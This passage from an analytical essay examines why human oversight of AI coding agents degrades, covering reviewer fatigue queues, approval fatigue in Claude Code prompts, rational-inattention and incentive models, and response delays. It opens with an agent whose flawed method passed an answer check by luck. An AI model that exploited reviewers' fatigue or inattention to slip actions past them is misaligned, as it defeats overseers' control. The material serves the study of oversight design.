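Such a quick check can miss a faulty method, as one of the laboratory's tasks shows. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers found the fault only when they examined how the agent had produced the answer.

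A well-chosen display can make the procedure quicker to check. For a task about walking, the lead researcher plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over two seconds. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis, and he can see this at a glance without reading the agent's log. Some errors don't show up in the plot. Python numbers array elements from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look normal.

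## Reviewers who get less reliable as the load rises

The queue calculations assumed that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't change with her workload. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an unreviewed preprint, drops that assumption. As in Wang and Rachev's model, software escalates the cases whose risk score reaches a threshold. Here the cases are a coding agent's proposed actions, and Turan calls the software a guard. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions pass unseen, but it also gives the reviewer more to read, which makes her less accurate in this model.

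### A reviewer who tires after 25 cases

The chance that she stops a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where ℓ is the action's position in her queue and *C* is the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. If *C* is 25, she stops every dangerous action among the first 25. She stops 80% of those in 35th place, 40% of those in 55th place and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan calls *C* her capacity, but it is a number of cases with no unit of time, so 25 reviews in ten minutes tire her as much as 25 spread over a day.

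Turan wrote and labelled 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. They include installing a software package, deploying to a test server, deletion commands in disguise, and commands that look alarming but do no harm. Of these, 42 are safe, 52 need approval and 31 should be blocked. The last two groups, 83 actions in all, count as dangerous. Turan then simulated the reviewer at every threshold:

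| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* at 25, the best threshold lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions, and full escalation lets through about 47. A plot of missed dangerous actions against the escalation rate is U-shaped, because the guard lets too many through below the best rate and the reviewer misses too many above it.

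### Where the turning point comes from

This example of the trade-off assumes that *C* is 25, that dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, and that the guard sorts actions fairly well. The totals are Turan's, but the numbers of dangerous actions among the first 40 and the first 80 are invented.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Missed by the guard | Missed by the reviewer | Total missed |
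|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 45 | 2 | 47 (57%) |
| 80 | 70 | 13 | 25 | 38 (46%) |
| 125 | 83 | 0 | 43 | 43 (52%) |

When the guard escalates 80 actions, the reviewer is certain on 25, averages 59% on the next 40 and manages 20% on the last 15. That comes to 65% overall, so she misses about 25 of the 70 dangerous ones. Escalating the other 45 actions removes the guard's 13 misses but adds 18 to hers. (Turan's own figure for full escalation is 57%, not 52%, probably because the dangerous actions come later than average in the list.)

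In this model, adding a case to the end of the queue never does harm, because a 20% chance of catching something is better than none. Safe actions do harm when they arrive among the dangerous ones and push them further back, to where she is more tired. With 80 cases already in the queue, adding one more at a random position reduces the total missed only if it has at least a 60% chance of being dangerous. Only 29% of the remaining 45 actions are dangerous. If she could review everything in order of risk, full escalation would never be worse than stopping sooner. That is difficult with a live agent, which often waits for one verdict before it proposes its next action.

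The turning point also depends on how far her reliability falls. In the same example, with a floor of 40% instead of 20%, escalating 80 actions and escalating all 125 both lead to about 34 misses. With a floor of 60%, full escalation is better, with 24 misses against 29. A reviewer who never tired would miss nothing under full escalation.

### What the simulation takes for granted

Turan acknowledges that the U-shape follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers, and proposes a study to do so. Turan calls the figures for missed danger lower bounds because the model's fresh reviewer never errs. Other assumptions push the figures up, since reliability falls from 100% to 20% within forty cases and no break restores it.

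The labels are one person's judgements. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions as three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the number of dangerous actions would be 38 or 80 depending on the persona. The personas may disagree more or less than human annotators would.

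The "dangerous" class is also broad, and a package installation that merely needed approval counts the same as a command that wipes a disk. Two thirds of the test actions are dangerous, whereas nearly all of an agent's actions in ordinary use are harmless.

### How much do people actually tire?

Turan credits Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) with the idea of a reviewer whom the system itself wears out. Their preprint, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, is about training a system both to classify cases and to decide which ones to hand to a person. In their model, the person warms up and then tires. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 cases, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases, passes 85% at about the 38th and settles near 70%. Only cases handed to the person add to the load, and each new session starts with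 the person rested. Their system was more accurate than earlier ones that assume constant human accuracy, but all the human experts were simulated.

Measurements of real people mostly show smaller declines than Turan's curve. Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to *Fatigue in radiology*, which notes that such studies are rare. In another study, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning and 72% late in the morning.

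*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites the mammogram study and adds an analysis of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 simple images. Only 18 of them (0.7%) were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first, and nine of those had failed the attention checks.

Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week. They based the variation on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts matched the final reports less well as each day went on. The match recovered somewhat around midday, but this recovery was smaller towards the end of the week. When scaled to the accuracy of real radiologists, the drift was too small to change which cases the system should hand over. Mou and colleagues therefore multiplied the swings within each day by three or six, in what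 they call a stress test. With these larger swings, a system that tracked the radiologist's fatigue did clearly better than one that ignored it.

Long shifts may hurt reviewers' accuracy more than long queues do. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiologists' errors came on average about nine hours into a shift and peaked between ten and twelve hours. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports that seniors at one hospital corrected trainees' emergency reports no more often at night than by day. The night shift handled about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day. The hospital limits shifts to twelve hours and requires a day's rest before a night shift.

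Radiologists' accuracy thus seems to fall by a few points in a day, or perhaps ten, while Turan's reviewer loses eighty. With declines as small as the radiologists', full escalation would be the safer policy in the worked example. But radiologists are trained for the task and regularly see disease. Someone approving an agent's actions is more like a doctor dismissing pop-up warnings.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

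Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Safety researchers call the habit of ignoring frequent warnings *alert fatigue*. To find its causes, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in New York, who received 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts in three and a half years (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*).

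Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, about 30% less for each extra reminder. If that pattern held for a single clinician, the number accepted per visit would be proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ, where *n* is the number shown. This is 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three and 0.96 for four, so a fourth reminder would slightly reduce the total number accepted. The median clinician already received 3.2 per visit.

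That looks like Turan's turning point in real data, but it supports a different mechanism. Acceptance depended on how many alerts arrived together and how many were repeats, not on how many patients a clinician saw or how many visits they handled in a year. It fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Turan's reviewer tires as the running total grows, whereas Ancker and colleagues' clinicians seem to have reacted to crowding and to warnings with no new information, though yearly totals could hide the effect of fatigue within a single afternoon. Acceptance also doesn't measure accuracy, since many overrides are justified.

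Interviews with hospital staff support the view that volume is only part of the problem. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. Nurses who receive frequent false alarms from wearable monitors sometimes switch them off, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*. Of the 48 studies of alerts in that review, 30 found mainly negative effects. Security analysts who triage warnings from monitoring software have a similar problem. Turan cites a 2025 survey of it, but the slope and the floor in the reviewer model do not come from security data.

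### Approval prompts in coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the coding agent's requests to run commands, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it counted, so the rise may not be real.

Anthropic attributes the high approval rate partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rate alone can't show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work, so they do push back on some things, but a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something different. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission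 checks switched off.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that tested attention directly. In a coding exercise with 1,053 paid professional testers, the software replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose by clicking "approve", although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic does not report whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one, so testers who click quickly may be over-represented among those who had already seen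 fifty.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), suggests a reason why users may review an agent's actions poorly from the first prompt, before any fatigue. The person approving the actions is also trying to get a job done with the agent, and each prompt interrupts that job.

The testers' refusal rate fell by about 70% over a session, close to the 80% fall in Turan's model, but the testers started at 17% instead of 100%. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example stops 17% of dangerous actions among her first fifty cases and 5% after that. She and the guard together then let through 74 of the 83 dangerous actions if the guard escalates 80 cases, and 75 if it escalates all 125. There is still a turning point, but moving the threshold to it stops only one more dangerous action. Raising her refusal rate on the first fifty cases from 17%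 to 50% would stop about fourteen more.

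## Overseers who choose how closely to look: rational inattention

A tester who approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment may have decided that the prompts were not worth reading, even if she was not tired. Economists study such decisions with models of *rational inattention*, in which a person chooses how much information to acquire, weighing its value against the attention it requires. Christopher Sims began this line of work, and in his 2003 model the person divides a fixed capacity for processing information among its possible uses. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), instead let her acquire as much information as she wants, with each bit reducing her payoff by the same amount.

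### Buying information before a decision

The overseer in this model starts with beliefs about what an agent's action might do. She can investigate anything in as much detail as she likes, but the effort required is proportional to the mutual information between the truth and what she learns. Matějka and McKay justify this assumption by imagining that she asks yes/no questions, each of which takes effort, since mutual information is proportional to the average number of questions she needs. She stops asking when the mistakes another question would prevent no longer justify the effort.

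Matějka and McKay prove that she then chooses option *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = *w*ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ/*k*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/*k*).

Here *v*ᵢ is the true payoff of option *i* in the case before her, which she only partly knows. The payoff she gives up for each nat of information is *k*, where a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The weight *w*ᵢ is the share of all cases in which she chooses option *i*. It works like a habit, because it depends on her prior beliefs and on *k* but not on the case. The sum runs over all the options.

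Suppose an overseer has two options with equal weights. If the better one is worth *k* more than the other, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3*k* more, 95% of the time. If information took no effort to get, she would always pick the better option, and if it took enough effort, she would always pick whichever looked better beforehand.

### When an overseer stops looking

Now let the options be to approve or to block an agent's action. A share *p* of actions is bad. Approving a bad one costs the overseer *L*, blocking a good one costs her *l*, and correct verdicts cost nothing. According to Matějka and McKay, the optimal weights are those that maximise the average of *k* ln Σ *w*ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ/*k*). If *w* is the share of actions she blocks, she therefore maximises

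*p* ln[(1 − *w*) exp(−*L*/*k*) + *w*] + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *w*) + *w* exp(−*l*/*k*)].

She never blocks anything if raising *w* slightly above zero does not increase this expression. Its slope at zero is *p*(exp(*L*/*k*) − 1) + (1 − *p*)(exp(−*l*/*k*) − 1), so she stops looking and approves everything when

*p* exp(*L*/*k*) + (1 − *p*) exp(−*l*/*k*) ≤ 1.

With *L* = 100 and *l* = 1, that happens when fewer than about one action in 3,000 is bad if *k* = 20, or fewer than about one in 320 if *k* = 50. The careful reviewer from the opening section spent thirty seconds on a verdict worth about 0.12 bits, so a nat takes her about six minutes. If *k* = 20 stands for those six minutes, wrongly blocking an action is as bad as losing about twenty seconds of her time, and approving a bad one is as bad as losing about half an hour.

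Above the threshold she looks, but not equally hard. With *k* = 20, the rule gives:

| Share of actions that are bad | Bad actions she blocks | Good actions she blocks | Bad actions approved per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 19% | 265 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 1.3% | 326 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 34% | 0.3% | 330 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100 |

In the first three rows, about one in 3,000 of the actions she approves is bad, however reliable the AI system is. Under the choice rule, an approved action is exp(−*L*/*k*) times as likely to be bad as a blocked one, and exp(*l*/*k*) times as likely to be good. These two ratios determine how likely an approved action is to be bad, and how likely a blocked one is, without depending on *p*. As the AI system improves, she reads less, and the approved actions stay as risky as before. When the rate of bad actions falls from one in 100 to one in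 2,000, she saves time and wrongly blocks fewer good actions, but slightly more bad ones get through. Further improvement reduces the number that get through only once she has stopped looking altogether.

(If more than about one action in twenty were bad, she would also stop looking, but would block everything.)

Her effort depends on what she believes *p* to be. If one action in 1,000 is bad and she knows it, she stops two thirds of the bad ones, but if she thinks the share is one in 10,000, she stops none. The preprint *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' misjudgement of an AI system's ability affects their effort, and so whether a better system improves joint results.

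### Paying for vigilance

An employer who wants more scrutiny could pay for it, but the rarer an AI system's errors are, the more the employer must pay people to keep checking for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the "human-AI contracting paradox".

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. A worker reviews the output of an AI system that errs with probability *p*. Her effort *e*, between 0 and 1, is invisible to the employer. Suppose that it costs her *e*²/2, that she catches an error with probability *e*, and that she earns *R* for each output that ends up correct. Her expected gain is

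*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2,

which is largest at *e* = *pR*. To get her to catch half the errors, the employer must set *R* = 1/(2*p*). That is 10 per output if the system errs 5% of the time, and 500 if it errs once in 1,000 outputs, although the effort costs her only 0.125 in both cases. Nearly all the money rewards outputs that would have been correct without her. Catching half the errors saves the employer *p*/2 times the loss from an error, so the scheme pays only if that loss exceeds about 1/*p*². At one error in 1,000, the loss would have to exceed a million.

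More elaborate pay schemes, including random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with colleagues, have the same problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. For simple per-item schemes it grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. For the most general schemes, with a worker who does not mind risk, the proof guarantees only that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*.

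The proof also assumes that pay is never negative. If the employer could fine the worker for each error she missed, the fine would still have to grow as 1/*p*, but she would pay it so rarely that its expected cost would stay at 0.25 per output in the example. This works only if she could afford the fine. Professional liability has a similar effect on doctors and engineers.

According to Wharton, managers may respond to the paradox by delaying better systems, accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Wharton recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

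Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI system's outputs. If the employer corrupts 5% of the outputs and pays the worker a bonus of 10 for each planted error she corrects, she again chooses *e* = 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.25 per output, however reliable the system is. The worker must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that achieving this is a practical question. Planting does not always beat simpler arrangements. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that adding catch trials did not detect more cancers than having two people read each image.

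Some evidence suggests that people do ease off when the AI system is good. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier argument by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues that giving AI too much authority can make people "fall asleep at the wheel". Fabrizio Dell'Acqua then tested 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications. According to Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduced their effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. A confident prediction acts like a lower *p*. The best design in their study left confident cases to the AI system and sent uncertain ones to people. Also showing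 people the AI prediction added almost nothing.

### Several agents competing for attention

In Sims's version of the model, the overseer has a fixed amount of attention. Matějka and McKay note that the same choice rule applies, with *k* now equal to the value to her of one more nat. That value rises as she oversees more agents with the same attention.

Suppose a supervisor divides a fixed amount of attention between two equally active agents. One in 100 of their actions is bad, *L* is 100 and *l* is 1, and she has just enough attention to make *k* equal to 20. If she takes on five more agents of the same kind, *k* rises to about 50. She now blocks 80% of bad actions instead of 97%, and wrongly blocks 35% of good ones instead of 19%. Both kinds of error increase because she knows less about each action.

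At *k* = 50, the overseer ignores any agent with fewer than one bad action in about 320, so an eighth agent with one in 1,000 would get no attention. At *k* = 20, she would have stopped two thirds of its bad actions. She ignores the reliable agent because the others need her attention more, and would keep watching it only if each of its mistakes caused her a loss of more than about 150.

### Advice that arrives before the check

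An AI system can also advise an overseer before she decides how closely to look. In the preprint *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) ask whether such advice can make her final decisions worse. They measure decision quality without subtracting anything for her effort, because she bears that burden privately and others usually cannot see it.

They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions if the truth can take only two values, such as good or bad, but that it can if there are three or more. In one of their examples, 30% of patients have a mild condition, 10% have a severe one, and 60% would be harmed by treatment. Treatment is worth 1 in mild cases, 3 in severe cases and −3 for patients it would harm, and not treating is worth 0. If each nat of information costs 1, a doctor without advice investigates, then treats 86% of severe cases, 44% of mild ones and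 about 1% of the patients she would harm. Her treatment decisions have an average payoff of 0.36.

Suppose an AI system now identifies every severe case and gives no information about the rest. The doctor treats all the severe cases. Among the others, one third are mild and two thirds would be harmed by treatment, so investigating is no longer worth the effort and she treats none of them. The average payoff falls to 0.30, even though the advice was perfectly accurate. The doctor is better off, because her payoff after effort rises from 0.12 to 0.30, but her patients are worse off.

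Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown". A code reviewer given a scanner that finds every security flaw might likewise stop looking for other kinds of fault. With four possible values, Chen and colleagues also find "attention dilution", in which advice draws the overseer's attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes. Where harm is possible, making the advice gradually more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it, so a mediocre adviser can lead to worse decisions than no adviser.

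### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied a problem close to the reviewer's since the 2000s. They ask people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and vary how often the target appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This *low-prevalence effect* also affects radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

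In signal detection theory, people could miss rare targets because their *sensitivity* falls, so they tell targets from non-targets less well, or because their *criterion* shifts, so they demand more evidence before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criteria shifted towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably.

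The logit rule gives much the same pattern. The odds that the overseer blocks a bad action are exp((*L* + *l*)/*k*) times the odds of blocking a good one, however rare bad actions are. Rarity changes only the weight *w*, which acts as a criterion. But a fixed amount of attention, with a sensible adjustment for rarity, would also produce this pattern, so it does not show that people choose how closely to look.

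Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Overseers seldom get such quick feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few had targets in less than 1%, so these experiments give little guidance about cases where one action in 3,000 is bad.

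### Do people choose their lapses?

The most direct test is *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), which analysed data from 60 people who searched for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Participants reported more mind wandering when targets were rare, and it accounted for most of the extra misses. Dewis and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole effect, since other studies have found other causes.

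People rarely decide when to daydream, so the lapses look less deliberate than the model suggests. Caruso and colleagues also suspect that the criterion shift comes from implicit learning rather than strategy, because summaries at the end of a block of images did not make the shift larger, but that comparison comes from a single publication.

Incentives still matter to some extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though a target's frequency influenced them more than its reward. Incentives might work by making people daydream less, without any calculation about each image.

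Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed several other experiments, which varied the reward for a correct judgement. In one, by Dean and Neligh, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize, depending on the round, and participants were right 67%, 71%, 72% and 75% of the time, respectively. Caplin and colleagues conclude that attention in this task was not fixed, since people could have done better at low stakes by looking as closely as they did at high stakes. Other tasks, such as counting balls and recognising shapes, gave the same result, but judging the size of an angle did not, perhaps because extra effort does not help much there.

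The ball experiment also shows a problem with the logit rule. With two equally likely answers, the rule makes the log odds of being right proportional to the reward. If *k* is set to match the 75% accuracy at the highest reward, the rule predicts 51% at the lowest, barely better than guessing, but people managed 67%. They were more attentive at low rewards than the rule predicts, and higher rewards improved their accuracy less. These are averages, though, and if some people find the task much easier than others, average accuracy could rise this slowly with reward even if each person follows the rule.

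The rule depends on measuring the effort of acquiring information by mutual information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that other measures lead to many other choice rules. For an overseer, mutual information implies that finding rare faults takes implausibly little effort. When one action in 3,000 is bad, learning for certain whether a given action is bad would take effort of about 0.06, or roughly one second of the reviewer's time. A person who has to read each action spends about the same time on it however rare the bad ones are. If a perfect check took thirty seconds and she could not refuse everything, she would read only when more than one action in sixty was bad. She would therefore stop reading long before the AI system's rate of bad actions fell to one in 3,000.

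### Whose loss the overseer counts

In all these calculations, *L* is the overseer's own loss from a mistake, and other people may lose far more. Suppose approving a bad action takes half an hour of the reviewer's time and fifty hours of other people's work. The 30-second check is then worthwhile for society whenever more than one action in 6,000 is bad, but worthwhile for her only when more than one in 60 is. Between those two rates, it is rational for her to approve actions without reading them, even though others would want her to read them.

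The overseer's private cost of blocking matters too. If her manager complains whenever she holds up good work, so that a wrongful block costs her 5 instead of 1, then under the logit rule she stops looking once bad actions are rarer than about one in 670, instead of one in 3,000.

Making the overseer bear more of the loss should help. Under the logit rule, raising *L* from 100 to 200 would cut the share of bad actions among those she approves from one in 3,000 to one in 450,000. There is reason to doubt so large an effect, because in the ball experiment a reward nineteen times larger raised accuracy by only eight percentage points.

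An organisation could also build the losses into what the overseer sees. The working paper *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two designs. One reports plain probabilities and leaves the user to weigh the costs, and the other includes the costs in training. The first is usually better, because training on costs tends to blur distinctions that the user might need later. The second can be better when working with probabilities takes mental effort. If a missed bad action costs 100 times as much as a wrongful block, the reviewer should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. A plain score of 3% looks safe, but weighted by those costs it would be 76%, and a reviewer who glanced at it would probably block the action. The weights would then reflect the organisation's losses instead of the reviewer's, though the organisation's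 losses may also be smaller than society's.

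## Machine decisions that outrun human response time

An overseer who reads everything closely can still act too late. The minimum data rate for an unstable process is the number of bits per hour she needs, but it does not limit how old those bits can be when she acts on them.

In the warehouse example, the gap between the stock and its target doubles every hour. Suppose the supervisor's hourly message is now perfectly precise. If her correction takes effect at once, the gap stays within a range ten units wide. If it takes effect four hours later, the range is 310 units wide, even if she knows the growth rate exactly and allows for every correction she has already ordered. More detailed messages cannot narrow this range, because an unforeseen change of five units, the most that sales or returns can cause in an hour, grows to 80 before she can cancel it, and the changes of the next few hours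 add to that.

The speed of growth also affects the two limits differently. If the gap doubled every half hour instead, the minimum data rate would only double, from one bit an hour to two, but growth over the four-hour delay would rise from sixteenfold to 256-fold.

### Why stronger corrections do not help

Suppose the supervisor orders corrections in proportion to the gap she sees. Let *p* be the growth rate of the gap *y*, *K* the strength of her corrections and *T* her response delay. The gap then changes at the rate

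*p* *y*(*t*) − *K* *y*(*t* − *T*).

With no delay, any *K* larger than *p* brings the gap to zero. With a delay, each correction answers a gap that no longer exists. It overshoots, and the next one answers the overshoot too late and swings back further. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the longest delay that a given *K* can tolerate:

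*T* = arccos(*p*/*K*) / √(*K*² − *p*²).

For a gap that doubles every hour, the growth rate *p* is about 0.69 per hour. Corrections five times as strong as the growth (*K* = 5*p*) fail once the delay exceeds 24 minutes. The limit is 52 minutes at *K* = 2*p* and 81 minutes at *K* = 1.1*p*. As *K* falls towards *p*, the limit approaches 1/*p*, or 87 minutes. Proportional correction of any strength therefore fails unless the delay *T* is shorter than 1/*p*.

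A process just inside that limit would swing wildly after every disturbance. In a worked example from the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) requires *p* × *T* to be below 0.33. In the warehouse, the correction would have to come within 29 minutes.

| Response delay (gap doubling every hour) | *p* × *T* | Growth before the correction takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 0.33 | 1.4 times |
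| 87 minutes | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 4 hours | 2.8 | 16 times |
| 8 hours | 5.5 | 256 times |

The condition applies to steering, where the supervisor has to keep making corrections. A stop button that permanently ends the growth can work at any delay, but the growth in the last column happens before the stop takes effect.

### Acting on a forecast

A supervisor can do better than proportional correction by correcting for the gap she expects when her order takes effect. If the gap is ten units now but will grow to 160 in the four hours her order takes to act, she orders a correction for 160 units, less whatever her earlier orders will have removed by then. Kunisch and Rodrigues use such forecasts to stabilise processes despite a delay. The design of the forecast matters, because the Smith predictor, the best-known early design, cannot stabilise an unstable process, according to *Optimal Estimation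 with Sensor Delay* (2022).

With a perfect model, the forecast removes the effect of the delay on any gap she already knows about. But if she knows only that the hourly growth factor is between 1.9 and 2.1, the ten units could grow to between 130 and 194. *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays* (2012) finds that the error a forecast can tolerate shrinks rapidly as the delay grows, and attributes this to the difficulty of the control problem, not to forecasting.

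A forecast cannot include a disturbance that has not happened yet, and each new disturbance grows by a factor of exp(*p* × *T*) before a correction takes effect. The same factor also limits accuracy. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that a feedback controller in a linear model must amplify some pattern of measurement errors by at least exp(*p* × *T*), whatever its design. Åström gives the same bound and a rule that links it to modelling errors. Under this rule, when the amplification is 16, a model error of about 6% can make the loop unstable.

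Leong and Doyle analyse a person balancing a stick upright on one hand, with a delay of about 0.3 seconds, most of it visual processing. By their formula, a 1.5-metre stick amplifies errors at least 2.6 times. A stick half as long falls faster, which raises the minimum to 3.8. If the person watches a point half a metre above her hand instead of one metre, the minimum for the longer stick rises from 2.6 to about 15, because the lower point shows less clearly that the stick is falling. A supervisor who watches an indicator that barely moves while trouble develops has a similar handicap, even if she reacts quickly.

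### The parts of a human delay

Human response delay is the total time it takes to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, get the authority to do it, and act. A person balancing a stick can respond in a fraction of a second because they skip most of these steps.

People take longest to notice a problem when nothing raises an alarm. The security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders detected in 2024 had been inside an organisation's network for a median of 11 days. An alarm makes this step much shorter. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers take over from their car's automation about 2.7 seconds after it asks them to, on average, though these drivers already know what they have to do.

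People take longer to understand a situation and decide what to do when it is unfamiliar. After US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines over New York in 2009, investigators asked pilots to fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some who turned back immediately reached a runway, but one pilot failed to reach one after first waiting 35 seconds to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and choose a response. Mitchell and colleagues point out that checking AI agents effectively requires slow, deliberate reasoning instead of quick habit, which makes the time needed to understand and decide hard to shorten.

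Getting authority to stop a system takes no time if the overseer already has it, but can take a whole weekend if the only person who has it is away. Acting can also be slow, because reversing a change may take far longer than making it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not be effective against agents that work at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request for approval made after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

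Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite a definition of meaningful human control that requires people to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". By the calculations above, whether a timeframe is adequate depends on how fast the problem grows as well as on the person. For example, four hours is ample time to respond to a fault that doubles every month.

Early warnings could help people notice a problem sooner. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew drones with deliberately damaged propellers. As a system nears instability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely. Across 247 flights, this resemblance in the rotor speeds rose with the damage, while a drone with 10% damage still flew almost normally. A randomly chosen measurement of this resemblance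 from a drone with 15% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 76% of the time. At 15% damage, the drone occasionally lost control in demanding conditions.

The signal did not show how close the drone was to losing control, or why, and it needed readings from normal flight for comparison. Nobody has shown that it works for software agents. The drones' filters removed misleading vibrations from the sensor readings but added to the delay. The same trade-off applies to any alarm, for example when an organisation has a second person confirm every alert before raising it.

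### Minutes, days and months

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators reconstructed the timing in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a large trader's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price of those futures fell by more than 5%. In the last 14 seconds of that fall, high-frequency trading programs traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

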